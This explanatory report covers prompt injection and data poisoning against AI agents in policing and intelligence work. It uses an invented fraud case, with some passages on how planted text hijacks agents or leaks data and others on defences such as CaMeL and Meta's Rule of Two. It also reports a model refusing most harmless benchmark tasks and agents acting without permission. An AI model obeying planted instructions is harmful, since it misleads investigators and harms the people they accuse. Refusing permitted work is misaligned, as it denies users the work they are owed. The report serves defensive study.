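The false memo would harm the bookkeeper before any court examined it. Police in England can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion, and the arrest may be lawful even if the information behind it turns out to be false. She could lose her job and her phone because three records seemed to agree.

If the case went to trial, the prosecution would have to disclose material that could reasonably undermine its case or help the defence. The emails in which the director discusses the invoices with the firm's owner would greatly help her defence. But if the unit also uses its agent to sort documents for disclosure, the agent could rely on the memo and mark those emails as irrelevant, so the compromise that produced the accusation would also hide evidence that undermines it.

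Chain of custody, the record of who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it, offers limited protection here. It lets the prosecution show that nobody altered an exhibit after officers seized it. The false memo would pass this check because it was on the mail server before the police arrived. The record proves where the memo came from, but not that it is true or that the agent summarised it fairly.

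The defence would want to know how the agent got from the memo to the accusation. Thorne lists questions a lawyer might ask, including what information the AI received, what it produced, whether anyone checked each claim against the original evidence, and whether a complete record of the interaction exists. The model's own explanation doesn't settle these questions, because it is newly generated text and may not describe what happened.

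For the fraud unit, a complete record would include every passage and tool result from the week, the notes at each stage, the standing instructions, and the exact version of the model. An expert could use it to establish what the agent read and did, in order, but still couldn't say with confidence why the agent gave the memo more weight than the invoices. Running the agent again might produce a different answer, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version by the time of the trial, which could be years later.

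Some of these records could help the defence. A log showing that the agent never looked up the director's name would be valuable to the bookkeeper's lawyer. If the unit had deleted its logs to save space, the bookkeeper would have lost that evidence and might never learn that it had existed.

English courts have begun to deal with simpler uses of AI. In *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026, the Court of Appeal considered a statement about the effect of a crime on its victim. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that a police officer had given Copilot the victim's interview and asked for a statement that would achieve the highest sentence. The officer's aim was clear from that single request. An agent, by contrast, takes hundreds of steps in a week, and the damaging influence may be in a document that no officer chose to give it.

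IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reports that in June police forces in England and Wales had paused the use of AI in court statements because of concerns about accuracy. The pause addresses a fairly visible part of the problem, but an agent can also shape a case by selecting which documents a detective sees before she writes a statement herself.

Rachel Watson, who heads the IOPC, has warned that misuse of AI could cause trials to collapse, according to Luck's *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*. Courts also have less drastic options. Mondaq's *A Witness's Own Use Of AI To Prepare For Cross-examination* describes *R v FGD*, a rape case in which the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare questions and suggested answers. The trial judge stopped the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed his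 decision because stopping a trial is a last resort and there were other ways to address the unfairness. It warned that such preparation could lead a court to consider excluding evidence.

A judge might similarly exclude the agent's summary in the container case and let the jury see the original documents. That would work well if the forged memo were the only problem and the defence knew about it. It would help much less if the agent had steered the whole investigation towards the bookkeeper, because officers would then never have collected much of the evidence against the director.

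An intelligence assessment may get even less scrutiny. A minister can act on it the same day, and the people it concerns have no lawyer who could ask what the AI agent read.

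## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A police force can try to stop the model from following planted text, limit what a deceived model can do, or keep planted text away from the model that chooses the actions. All three protect an agent's actions better than its conclusions. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection strong in only 32 of the 278 tested pairings of an attack with a safeguard, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

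### Making the model harder to fool

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection. They show it many examples in which a tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and adjust its weights to make it more likely to follow the request. The aim is an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from outside has no authority. An agency pays nothing extra for this, but if it fine-tunes the model on old case files, it should test the model's resistance again. Further training can weaken the effects of earlier training, as it did with one of the backdoors in the 250-document study.

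Marking changes the text the model receives. In spotlighting, for example, software might put an unusual character between the words of a seized email, or encode the whole email, so that it looks different from the detective's request throughout. Sandwich prompting repeats the detective's request after the email. Both use few resources, though a weak model may struggle to read encoded text.

Screening puts another program in front of the agent. A classifier scores each passage and flags or blocks the suspicious ones. DataFilter, a more elaborate screen, is a separate model that receives the user's request and the untrusted text and returns the text without the planted instructions.

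Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such defences generally depend on behaviour a model has learned, so they provide no hard guarantee. Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but attackers who keep adapting have found attacks that it missed. Marks added to the text are just more tokens, and the model may give them too little weight. A screening model reads the same hostile text as the agent and can make its own mistakes. Meta's newer classifier did little better than chance on emails that falsely claimed authority.

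Screening also takes staff time. As an invented example, suppose the director has planted 200 instructions in the fraud unit's 4 million documents. The unit runs every document through a classifier that catches 90% of planted instructions and wrongly flags one innocent document in a thousand. It gets 180 correct alerts and about 4,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 23 is real. Reviewing them all at two minutes each takes about 140 hours.

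That may still be worthwhile, because an instruction to police software is good evidence that its author expected an investigation, so the unit should flag and keep such text. But even a perfect screen would let through the forged memo that blames the bookkeeper, because the memo contains no instructions.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Other defences are designed on the assumption that planted text will sometimes work. One is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs. A login alone doesn't achieve this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

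The fraud unit's agent needs to check whether the case database mentions the director, but it doesn't need the name of the person who complained about him. The database could return only the date and reference number of the complaint, and the detective could open the record herself. Planted text couldn't make the agent leak the complainant's name, because the agent would never have it. Opening each record would take the detective a minute or two.

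*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also describes controls that grant an agent access to sensitive information once, for a single task. The brief treats a fuller version, in which permissions change from step to step, as an open research problem. One-time access would be a nuisance for recurring work, since someone or something has to grant it again each time.

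Isolation limits where an agent's actions can take effect. An agent that opens seized files could run on a machine with no network connection and no passwords for other systems. An injection that would cause a leak elsewhere might then, at worst, make the agent's answer wrong.

Keeping data from getting out is harder when the agent has to read the web, because opening a page can itself leak data. Some developers block automatic visits to addresses that aren't already in a public index, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This would stop the agent from opening a page on the director's site with the complainant's name in the address, since no search engine would have listed that address. But investigators often need pages that no search engine has listed. A slower alternative is to have a separate program, with no access to the case, collect the pages and save copies for the agent to read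 offline.

For the remaining consequential actions, the agent can ask a person for approval. The Frontier Model Forum worries that users who click through such requests create an illusion of oversight. It should help if the unit reserves approval for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as naming someone to another agency. It should also help if ordinary software fills in the approval form with the recipient, the exact data to be sent and the documents behind the request, so that the detective doesn't have to rely on the agent's explanation.

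### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these ideas into a test that a developer can apply to a design. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three in one session shouldn't operate autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers harmful actions as well as leaks, because [C] includes any change the agent can make.

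The fraud unit's agent has all three properties, so the unit would have to give one of them up.

| Property given up | What the agent could still do | What the unit would lose |
|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy inputs | Search police records and send requests | The seized documents and the suspects' websites, which are most of the job |
| [B] Sensitive data | Read public websites and send requests | The case database, and also the seized mail, which is private |
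| [C] Changes and outside contact | Read the seized mail, the case database and saved web pages, and draft a report | Speed, because the detective must send each request herself |

Giving up [C] is the only realistic choice. An agent that reads seized mail or intercepted messages already has [A] and [B], because the text is both hostile and private, so it can't safely have [C] as well without supervision.

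Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. The fraud unit could collect the maintenance company's website this way on Monday morning and open the seized mail that afternoon.

The rule has two weaknesses in police work. Notes can carry planted text into a later session that appears to have no untrustworthy inputs, so the unit has to count any note based on a suspect's document as [A]. An agent with only [A] and [C] can also do more harm than Meta suggests. If planted text on the director's website led it to ask another force about an honest competitor, the request would carry police authority even though the agent had seen no private data. The rule would prevent this only if the unit treated its own messaging system as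 sensitive.

### Separating the plan from the text

A more ambitious approach is to prevent the model that chooses the actions from ever reading untrusted text. In 2023 Willison proposed a two-model arrangement he called the dual LLM pattern, which Google DeepMind developed into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains clearly how the parts work together. Monday's enquiry in the container case would go as follows.

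1. The detective asks where the investors' money went. A privileged model receives her question and descriptions of the available tools, but no documents. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The plan might be to find the large regular payments, identify each company that received them, look up its directors and request its tax filings.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results without showing them to the privileged model.
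3. When the plan needs someone to read a document, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a set form, such as a company's name or an amount.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from that value inherits the restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels on the data going into the call, and allows or refuses it.

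The paragraph on the director's website reaches only the quarantined model. It could make that model return a false name, but it can't add a new kind of action to the plan. The label still records that the name came from a suspect's website, and a policy could stop the agent from sending such a name to another agency without the detective's approval. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these labels, gives a similar example in which an email address that a quarantined model extracts from an untrusted email remains untrusted.

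The labels are necessary because separating the models protects only the sequence of actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that hostile text can still influence what the quarantined model returns, and therefore the data in a tool call. For example, such text could make the agent ask the right tax office about the wrong company without departing from the plan.

CaMeL checks its policies while the plan is running, so a long enquiry may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues, who include researchers from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, add a check before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a map of every path it could take and tests each path against rules. In their notation, the fraud unit could write

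**AG**(request_bank_records ⇒ detective_approved)

where **AG** means "at every point on every possible path". If a path breaks the rule, the software shows the privileged model which one, so the model can add the missing approval step. This avoids wasted work, but the map simplifies loops and may therefore reject some safe plans.

### What CaMeL costs

The most recent figures for CaMeL come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom helped design it. They tested it on teams of agents, in which a central agent passes parts of a task to specialists. One test used 112 industrial maintenance tasks, and the other used AgentDojo's 97 tasks, divided among several agents. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and also includes multi-CaMeL, a new version for such teams.

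| Model | Industrial, no CaMeL | Industrial, CaMeL | Industrial, multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, no CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
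| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 scored low on AgentDojo partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because the test resembles an attack. CaMeL reduced its completion rate on the tasks it didn't refuse from 91.1% to 84.4%. The reduction was generally smaller for stronger models, which is a problem for agencies that have to run weaker models on their own computers.

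CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate on the AgentDojo tasks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL reduced it to zero. For GPT-5.5, however, the rate was already zero without CaMeL, so the defence lowered task completion by 13 percentage points with no measured reduction in successful attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that better attacks might have succeeded. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on the data going into tool calls, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the text. Adding policies would probably reduce completion further.

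Most of the tasks failed because the plan has to be complete before anyone has seen the data. In some, a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but the program couldn't add one. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period or machine and returned data for a similar one, and the rest of the plan ran unchanged. A fraud unit that asked for March's payments and received April's could easily miss the mistake.

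Investigations are unusually hard to plan in advance because each discovery raises the next question. The plan can provide for some discoveries, for instance by looking up every company that received a large payment, but not for unexpected ones. The detective could read the results and type the next request herself, which slows the enquiry to her pace but keeps her in charge of its direction. However, her request would count as trusted, so if she reads the false memo and asks the agent to investigate the bookkeeper, the director's claim will still have influenced the plan.

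Agents can make the same mistake, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. They asked a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address. The central agent included both the summary and the planted instruction in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data to the outside address.

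Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains material from a tool result. The same arrangement could stop text planted in a seized email from becoming an instruction to the tax authority's agent, but only if both the fraud unit and the tax authority adopted it.

### Labels that last

An agent can safely use Monday's notes on Wednesday only if the notes keep their CaMeL labels. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a system for agents that keep results between requests, stores each result with its label. When the agent makes a new plan, the planning model receives only a description of the stored result, such as "company names from invoices".

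Each label has a level of secrecy *c* and a level of trust *i*. If the levels form a simple ladder, combining two pieces of data gives

(*c*₁, *i*₁) ⊔ (*c*₂, *i*₂) = (max(*c*₁, *c*₂), min(*i*₁, *i*₂))

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is as secret as the more secret piece and only as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. If the agent summarises a suspect's email together with a police intelligence record, the summary is as secret as the record and only as trustworthy as the email.

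This strictness reduces the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. With a small OpenAI model, SPA completed 53.0% of them when it fixed the plan in advance but didn't enforce the labels, and 29.0% when it also enforced the labels. The checks rejected about half of all runs, usually because the plan used outside data in an action that required trusted data. They reduced the number of successful attacks from 4 of 949 to none. The attacks mostly tried to plant instructions and rarely tried to plant a false value for later use, which the labels are best at stopping, so this apparently poor trade-off may understate the labels' value.

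Almost everything in a fraud investigation would have a low-trust label, because it comes from suspects. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could raise the trust level of a particular value after an explicit check. The detective could do this for the maintenance company's registration number once she has found it in the official register. This would make the system more useful but take more of her time.

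Labels can also miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. Suppose a plan opens one page on the director's site if the database contains a complaint about him, and another page if it doesn't. Neither address contains police data, but the director can work out the answer from which page the agent opened. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) says that labels which track only data are not enough for such plans, and that CaMeL has a strict mode designed to cover them. It also shows that refusals can leak information, because an attacker who can see the contents of a refused request may learn something about the private data behind it. Showing only which tool the agent tried to use avoids this.

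### A safe agent can still write a false report

Suppose the fraud unit adopts the strictest version of these defences. Its agent has no outside connection, the privileged model never receives a seized document, and every value has a label. The quarantined model processes the forged memo and returns the claim that the bookkeeper issued the false invoices. The interpreter correctly labels the claim as coming from the firm's mail server, and the program puts it in the draft. The report then accuses an innocent woman, even though no step violated a policy.

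Restricting an agent's actions doesn't ensure that its summary of hostile text is true. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't cover misinformation in the agent's answer, and lists such misinformation among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That ranking is reasonable for an email assistant but not for an agent used by an intelligence service.

Stricter labels don't solve the problem. SPA can hide low-trust material from the user, but a detective who asked what the suspects wrote would then get an almost empty report.

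The separation still helps the analysis a little if the plan sends documents to the quarantined model one at a time. An instruction hidden in one email then can't change what the model extracts from the next one. Asking for specific facts in a set format may also help, as it did in Nakajima's tests. But processing documents separately requires many more model calls, and a model that sees only one document at a time can't detect contradictions between them.

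### Checking the conclusions

Protecting the report itself depends mostly on old investigative habits, which software can make easier. One is to record where every claim came from. Each sentence in Friday's draft should link to the exact words in a document and show who wrote the document and how the police got it. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear there. The agent's notes need the same links, so that a claim such as "an auditor confirmed the containers exist" can't lose its source and be treated as fact.

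Good links make a false claim easier to investigate, but a link to the forged memo would still be accurate. The detective's best check is to ask someone the suspects don't control to confirm the claim. She could phone the accountant on a number from the professional register, since the number on the memo may belong to the director. Checking a draft with 30 claims at ten minutes each would take her five hours, so it makes sense to start with the claims that accuse someone or rule someone out.

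The unit also has to preserve the originals. It should save each web page as its software received it, and an image of the page as a person would have seen it. Text that appears in only one of them may be hidden. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, lets an expert confirm later that the copy is intact. This mostly requires storage, and it protects the unit if the director edits his website the day after the agent's visit.

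Neither measure reveals what the agent left out. To find omissions, a second reader has to go through the material without seeing the agent's conclusions. A model from another company is the cheapest option, but attacks that work on one model often work on others. The second model should at least start from the seized documents, because if it starts from the first agent's notes, it will miss whatever they omit.

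A person can read a sample. Suppose a forensic accountant lists the firm's largest payments from the bank statements, and the maintenance company is near the top. The agent set aside 2,000 documents that mention it, of which 40 contradict the draft. If the detective reads 100 of the 2,000 at random, her chance of finding at least one of the 40 is

1 − (1 − 40/2,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If she instead read 1,000 documents from the whole collection of 4 million, her chance would be about 1%. A sample is useful only if something other than the agent tells her where to look, such as the bank's own records. (The numbers are invented, but the difference would be similar in any large case.)

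Finally, someone must check that apparently separate sources really are separate. If O(*r*) is the set of original documents from which a record *r* derives, two records can count as independent evidence only if

O(*r*₁) ∩ O(*r*₂) = ∅

The memo, the agent's note and the other force's intelligence record all fail this test because they come from the same email. Software could apply the test, as long as the other force had kept the link. The unit should therefore have stated in its original enquiry that its suspicion came from an unverified document on a suspect's server.

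Passing the test doesn't prove that two documents are independent. The director could send a memo and publish the same story on a website under another name, and the two documents would have different recorded origins. An analyst still has to ask who controls each source and how its author could have known. Intelligence services have experience with this, but a link to a human source may reveal who the source is. They may have to restrict the full record to a few people and tell other readers only that two reports share an origin.

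### Keeping poison out

Planted data needs some different precautions because it may cause harm months after it enters the system. Detecting it afterwards has worked poorly. Truong-Le and colleagues judged that two defences against AgentPoison, the memory attack, gave only limited protection. One filtered out text with unusually high perplexity, and the other rephrased the user's question so that it might no longer match the trigger. Further training on clean data also did little against BadAgent, a backdoor that attackers plant through fine-tuning.

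Agencies that train their own models can keep suspects' raw text out of the training data where possible, limit how much any one case contributes, and record which files went into each version. Excluding or limiting this data makes the model less useful, because a system that sorts fraudsters' emails learns most from real examples of them. An agency could reasonably decide that searching case files with an ordinary model is good enough.

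Digital signatures help with records and software from known suppliers. They let the recipient confirm who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. The tax authority could sign its filings, for example, so that nobody could pass off a forgery as genuine. But a signature doesn't show that the content is true or the software harmless. Truong-Le and colleagues describe tools that behave well during inspection and change after installation. An agency can lock the version it uses and test each update in isolation before giving it access to real data. This delays updates, including some that fix security flaws.

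Nobody can vouch in this way for a suspect's mail server, so the agent's memory needs its own controls. The simplest is to delete the agent's notes after each session. Kim and colleagues treat memory as one of several features that make an agent both more useful and easier to attack, with permanent memory at the risky end. But without notes, Wednesday's session would have to repeat Monday's work.

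A compromise is to let the agent propose notes while ordinary software decides what to store. The software could refuse notes without a source, add a label and an expiry date to those it stores, and require the detective's approval for any note that names a new suspect. SPA suggests that controlled memory can remain useful. When an earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. However, Girrens and Wang concede that the attacks used were a weak test of delayed memory poisoning.

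### Cleaning up afterwards

Researchers have paid little attention to what an agency should do once an attack has worked. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 247 are meant to prevent attacks and 141 to detect them. Only 14 repair a compromised system and 2 support recovery. The steps below are therefore based mostly on ordinary practice after a computer break-in. They apply once the detective has discovered that the memo is a forgery.

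1. Pause the agent and revoke its credentials, so that it can't send more requests. Anyone whose name it may have leaked needs a warning immediately.
2. Copy the logs, notes and search index before changing anything, because the defence may be entitled to see them.
3. Find everything that derives from the memo, including notes, drafts and outgoing requests.
4. Remove the memo from the search index, but keep the evidence copy. Delete the affected notes or restore an earlier version.
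5. Tell every recipient which statement was false. Ask them to attach the correction to the original record, and to pass it on to anyone they told.
6. Run the original enquiry again from the seized documents, and have someone compare the results.

The third step is easier when every note has a provenance label, because software can then list what came from the memo in minutes. Without labels, the unit has to restore everything to the state it was in before the agent first read the memo, and it loses all the legitimate work done since then. If the agent read the memo in January and the detective discovers the forgery in March, the unit loses two months of work.

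Recovery is harder if the fault is in the model itself. The force can go back to an earlier version only if it kept a copy or the vendor still offers one, and that version may have the same fault. A log of which model version handled each case would at least narrow down which past cases need checking.

The correction sent to the other force works only if someone there finds the old record and amends it, which is extra work to fix another unit's mistake. The fraud unit should ask for written confirmation and follow up with recipients who don't reply.

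## What do governments require, and should agencies use agents on hostile material at all?

Governments have issued far more advice than law on AI agents. A police force could skip most of the defences described so far without breaking any rule written for agents, and an intelligence service could skip even more. Agencies therefore largely decide for themselves whether to use agents on hostile material.

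### The joint guidance of May 2026

The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Most of these bodies belong to intelligence services, so they advise caution about work they know.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups. The last column of the table applies each group to the invented fraud unit.

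| Risk group | What can go wrong | In the fraud unit |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, and so does anyone who hijacks it | The agent can read the name of every complainant |
| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions only once, or systems are poorly separated | The agent can still open the case database after finishing the task that required it |
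| Behaviour | An agent does harm through its own error or because an attacker manipulated it | Planted text makes it ask another force about an honest competitor |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | The tax authority's agent trusts text that came from a suspect's email |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out which step caused an outcome | The detective can't explain why the bookkeeper became a suspect |

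The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that every agent inherits from its language model, and warn that each extra component, such as web search or memory, gives attackers another way in. They recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, filters for planted instructions, and separate agents for reading and acting. But they say controls on incoming text can only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

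Their advice on protecting an agent's conclusions is less thorough. They want agents to show where the key parts of an answer came from, and organisations to confirm critical points against multiple sources, but they don't say the sources must be independent. The accusation against the bookkeeper would have passed this check, because three records seemed to support it.

The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the fraud unit's agent, since seized mail is sensitive and a wrong report could get someone arrested. It would rule out most intelligence work too. Yet the same document recommends requiring both a person's approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which makes sense only if some organisations will give agents high-stakes work. An agency could therefore cite the guidance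 to support either using agents or avoiding them.

A police force could follow the stricter reading by starting with tasks such as checking public company registers. The agencies also suggest considering whether a simpler tool than an agent would be enough. In the container case, a short program that totalled the payments in the bank statements would have put the maintenance company near the top of the list, whatever its director had written in his emails.

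The guidance is advisory, so a police force does not break the law by ignoring it. But an inspector or a defence lawyer could ask why the force disregarded its own government's specialists.

### Other official advice

The UK's NCSC issued two further warnings in August 2026, after AI models acted without permission. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports that on 4 August the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the incidents a serious reminder of the risks. The centre issued interim advice on 20 August, which ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* notes also covers public sector organisations.

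The August advice is more practical than the joint guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre tells organisations to decide how much autonomy a system needs before they deploy it, and not to rely only on safeguards built into the model. For riskier uses, it recommends a sandbox that blocks all network connections except those the task requires. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials, and a named person should be responsible for it. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that organisations must also be able to shut an agent down immediately.

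These measures would help against both a hijacked agent and one that misbehaves by itself, but would do little against a corrupted report. The centre is still working on formal guidance to replace the interim version.

The NSA and several partner agencies addressed data poisoning earlier, in *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which recommends that organisations get training and operating data from reliable sources, record its provenance, and use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. This is sound advice for a force that buys a dataset, but an investigator can't replace a suspect's mail server with a more reliable source. A hash taken on the day of the raid would only show whether files had changed since then, so it wouldn't expose a memo that had already been forged.

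### European law

The European Union has the most specific law. Article 15 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection seems to fit the last description, though the article doesn't use the term.

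The act's Annex III lists the police uses that count as high-risk, including AI intended to evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess the risk that a person will offend, or profile people during an investigation. The fraud unit's agent is a borderline case. A tool that only finds documents might avoid the high-risk duties, because the act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that don't involve profiling. But by Friday the agent has judged which invoices are suspicious and drafted a case against a named person, which looks much more like evaluating evidence.

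Article 15 applies mainly to the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A police force that connects a commercial model to its own case database and web reader could be the provider of the resulting agent, and would then have to comply with Article 15 itself.

The duties for these listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European police force could use such an agent without having to show that it meets Article 15.

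Intelligence services will mostly remain outside the act even after that date, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of body runs them. A security service that reads intercepted messages would have no duty under Article 15, while a fraud unit using the same software might. If the security service lent its system to detectives for an ordinary criminal case, that use would come under the act.

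Even full compliance might not have helped the bookkeeper. The forged memo is just a false document, so it exploits no vulnerability in the software. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but an agent that correctly summarises a false memo could arguably meet that standard.

### What binds American agencies

The main US rules for intelligence services are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. This presidential order binds the agencies it addresses, including the CIA and the FBI, but gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. It requires agencies to adopt AI faster and ensure that it is reliable, robust and controllable.

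The memorandum doesn't mention prompt injection or data poisoning, although its definition of incident response covers adversarial attacks. It leaves the detail to later documents. Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days, until 3 October, to develop baseline AI security practices and submit standard testing methods for review. Some of this material may never become public, because the memorandum has a classified annex.

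Two of the memorandum's provisions could affect these attacks in ways it doesn't discuss. It orders agencies to start exchanging data and models for common tasks, which would let one agency reuse another's work but could also spread a poisoned dataset or model. It also says that no company should be able to materially modify an AI system that agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That protects agencies from a vendor who tampers with a model, but it could delay an urgent fix like the one for EchoLeak, which Microsoft made on its own servers without customers having to do anything.

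*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy organisation EPIC, argues that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 and its related guidance. A separate June memorandum sets out who is accountable for the cybersecurity of national security systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026).

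Congress has been more explicit. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, quotes the defence act for 2026, which directs the Pentagon to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI that covers "adversarial prompt injection" and model tampering. The act also calls for a security framework that Pentagon contractors would have to follow. These provisions cover the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but not the CIA. Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, complains that the framework has no deadline and that some leading AI developers no longer supply the Pentagon.

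A White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, such as testing before use. It covers federal police work outside national security systems. State and local forces are largely outside these rules, but those that use the FBI's criminal records must follow the FBI's CJIS Security Policy, which draws on NIST SP 800-53, a federal catalogue of security controls.

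That catalogue predates AI agents. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026) points out that the catalogue assumes logs can show which actor took each action, which becomes very difficult once agents create other agents. The paper was written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that concentrates on hostile states. NIST, the US standards institute, is working on additions for agents but had not finished them by early 2026, when federal agencies were already deploying agents.

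Some states have passed their own laws. California's SB 524 (2025) requires police to disclose when AI helped write a report, keep the first AI draft, and record which footage the software used. A similar law would have helped with the frog error in Utah. It would be less useful for the fraud unit, whose agent took its mistakes from documents, not footage.

### What binds British agencies

Britain has no general AI statute, so police must apply older laws to AI. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires forces to keep personal data appropriately secure, take reasonable steps to keep it accurate, and log who consulted or disclosed it. If planted text made the agent leak the complainant's name, the force might have broken the security duty, depending on which precautions were reasonable. The NCSC's advice isn't law, but it could influence that judgment.

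The rules on criminal investigations matter at least as much. Under a statutory code, investigators in England and Wales must pursue all reasonable lines of enquiry, whether they point towards or away from the suspect. The investigator keeps this duty even if an agent chose the searches. A detective whose agent had silently dropped the director could have unknowingly breached it.

Intelligence services come under Part 4 of the same act, which also requires appropriate security but allows wide exemptions for national security. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 restricts how they intercept, keep and examine material. Neither law specifies how a service should test whether a suspect's text can mislead its software.

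The rest is policy. The government's code of practice on the cyber security of AI is voluntary. Chief constables have endorsed a national covenant on using AI, which commits forces to principles such as transparency and robustness, but a defendant can't sue if a force breaks it.

### Can an agency contain the flaw?

The AI Now Institute, whose researchers got coding agents to run a malicious program, gives the strictest advice. It argues that developers can't repair the flaw in current models and that restricting an agent's autonomy won't fully solve the problem. It therefore advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, or if its output informs security-critical decisions.

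That condition rules out most intelligence analysis, even by an agent that can't send messages. It is also the strongest part of AI Now's position, because better permissions don't prevent false reports. But the same reasoning would also rule out using informants, who may be lying. Intelligence services can't eliminate that risk, so they check what informants tell them before relying on it. Agents add a new problem only to the extent that their reports are harder to check than those of informants.

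Mahmood accepts that attackers can hijack every leading model. He thinks agencies can contain the damage with limited access to information, sandboxes, tamper-resistant logs and automated monitoring, in which a small trusted model watches a larger one and refers suspicious actions to a person. The results for CaMeL support him on containing harmful actions. The monitoring is less certain because any hostile text the monitor reads could mislead it too, although he cites research on filtering what the agent passes to it.

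His argument is weakest for agents that can read both classified files and the open web. He says intelligence teams will almost certainly benefit from them, but concedes that web access would give a hijacked agent a way to leak secrets. Classified networks rely on physical separation and on compartments, which restrict each person to certain files, and the designers of those compartments assumed human users. Letting the agent read saved pages offline would avoid the leak, but lose some of the speed that made combining the two sources attractive.

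Poisoned models are harder for an agency to contain. Mahmood relays an account of a lone researcher who planted text in public code repositories in 2025 and later used it to get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained on that text. He argues that if one person could do this, a state could do far worse. The incident suggests that poisoned text can affect a commercial model, but getting past a safeguard is simpler than making a model quietly ignore one company. Mahmood proposes requiring the Pentagon to buy only from developers that meet standards for filtering data, vetting staff and auditing models. This is sensible, though he admits that current audits don't reliably detect tampering.

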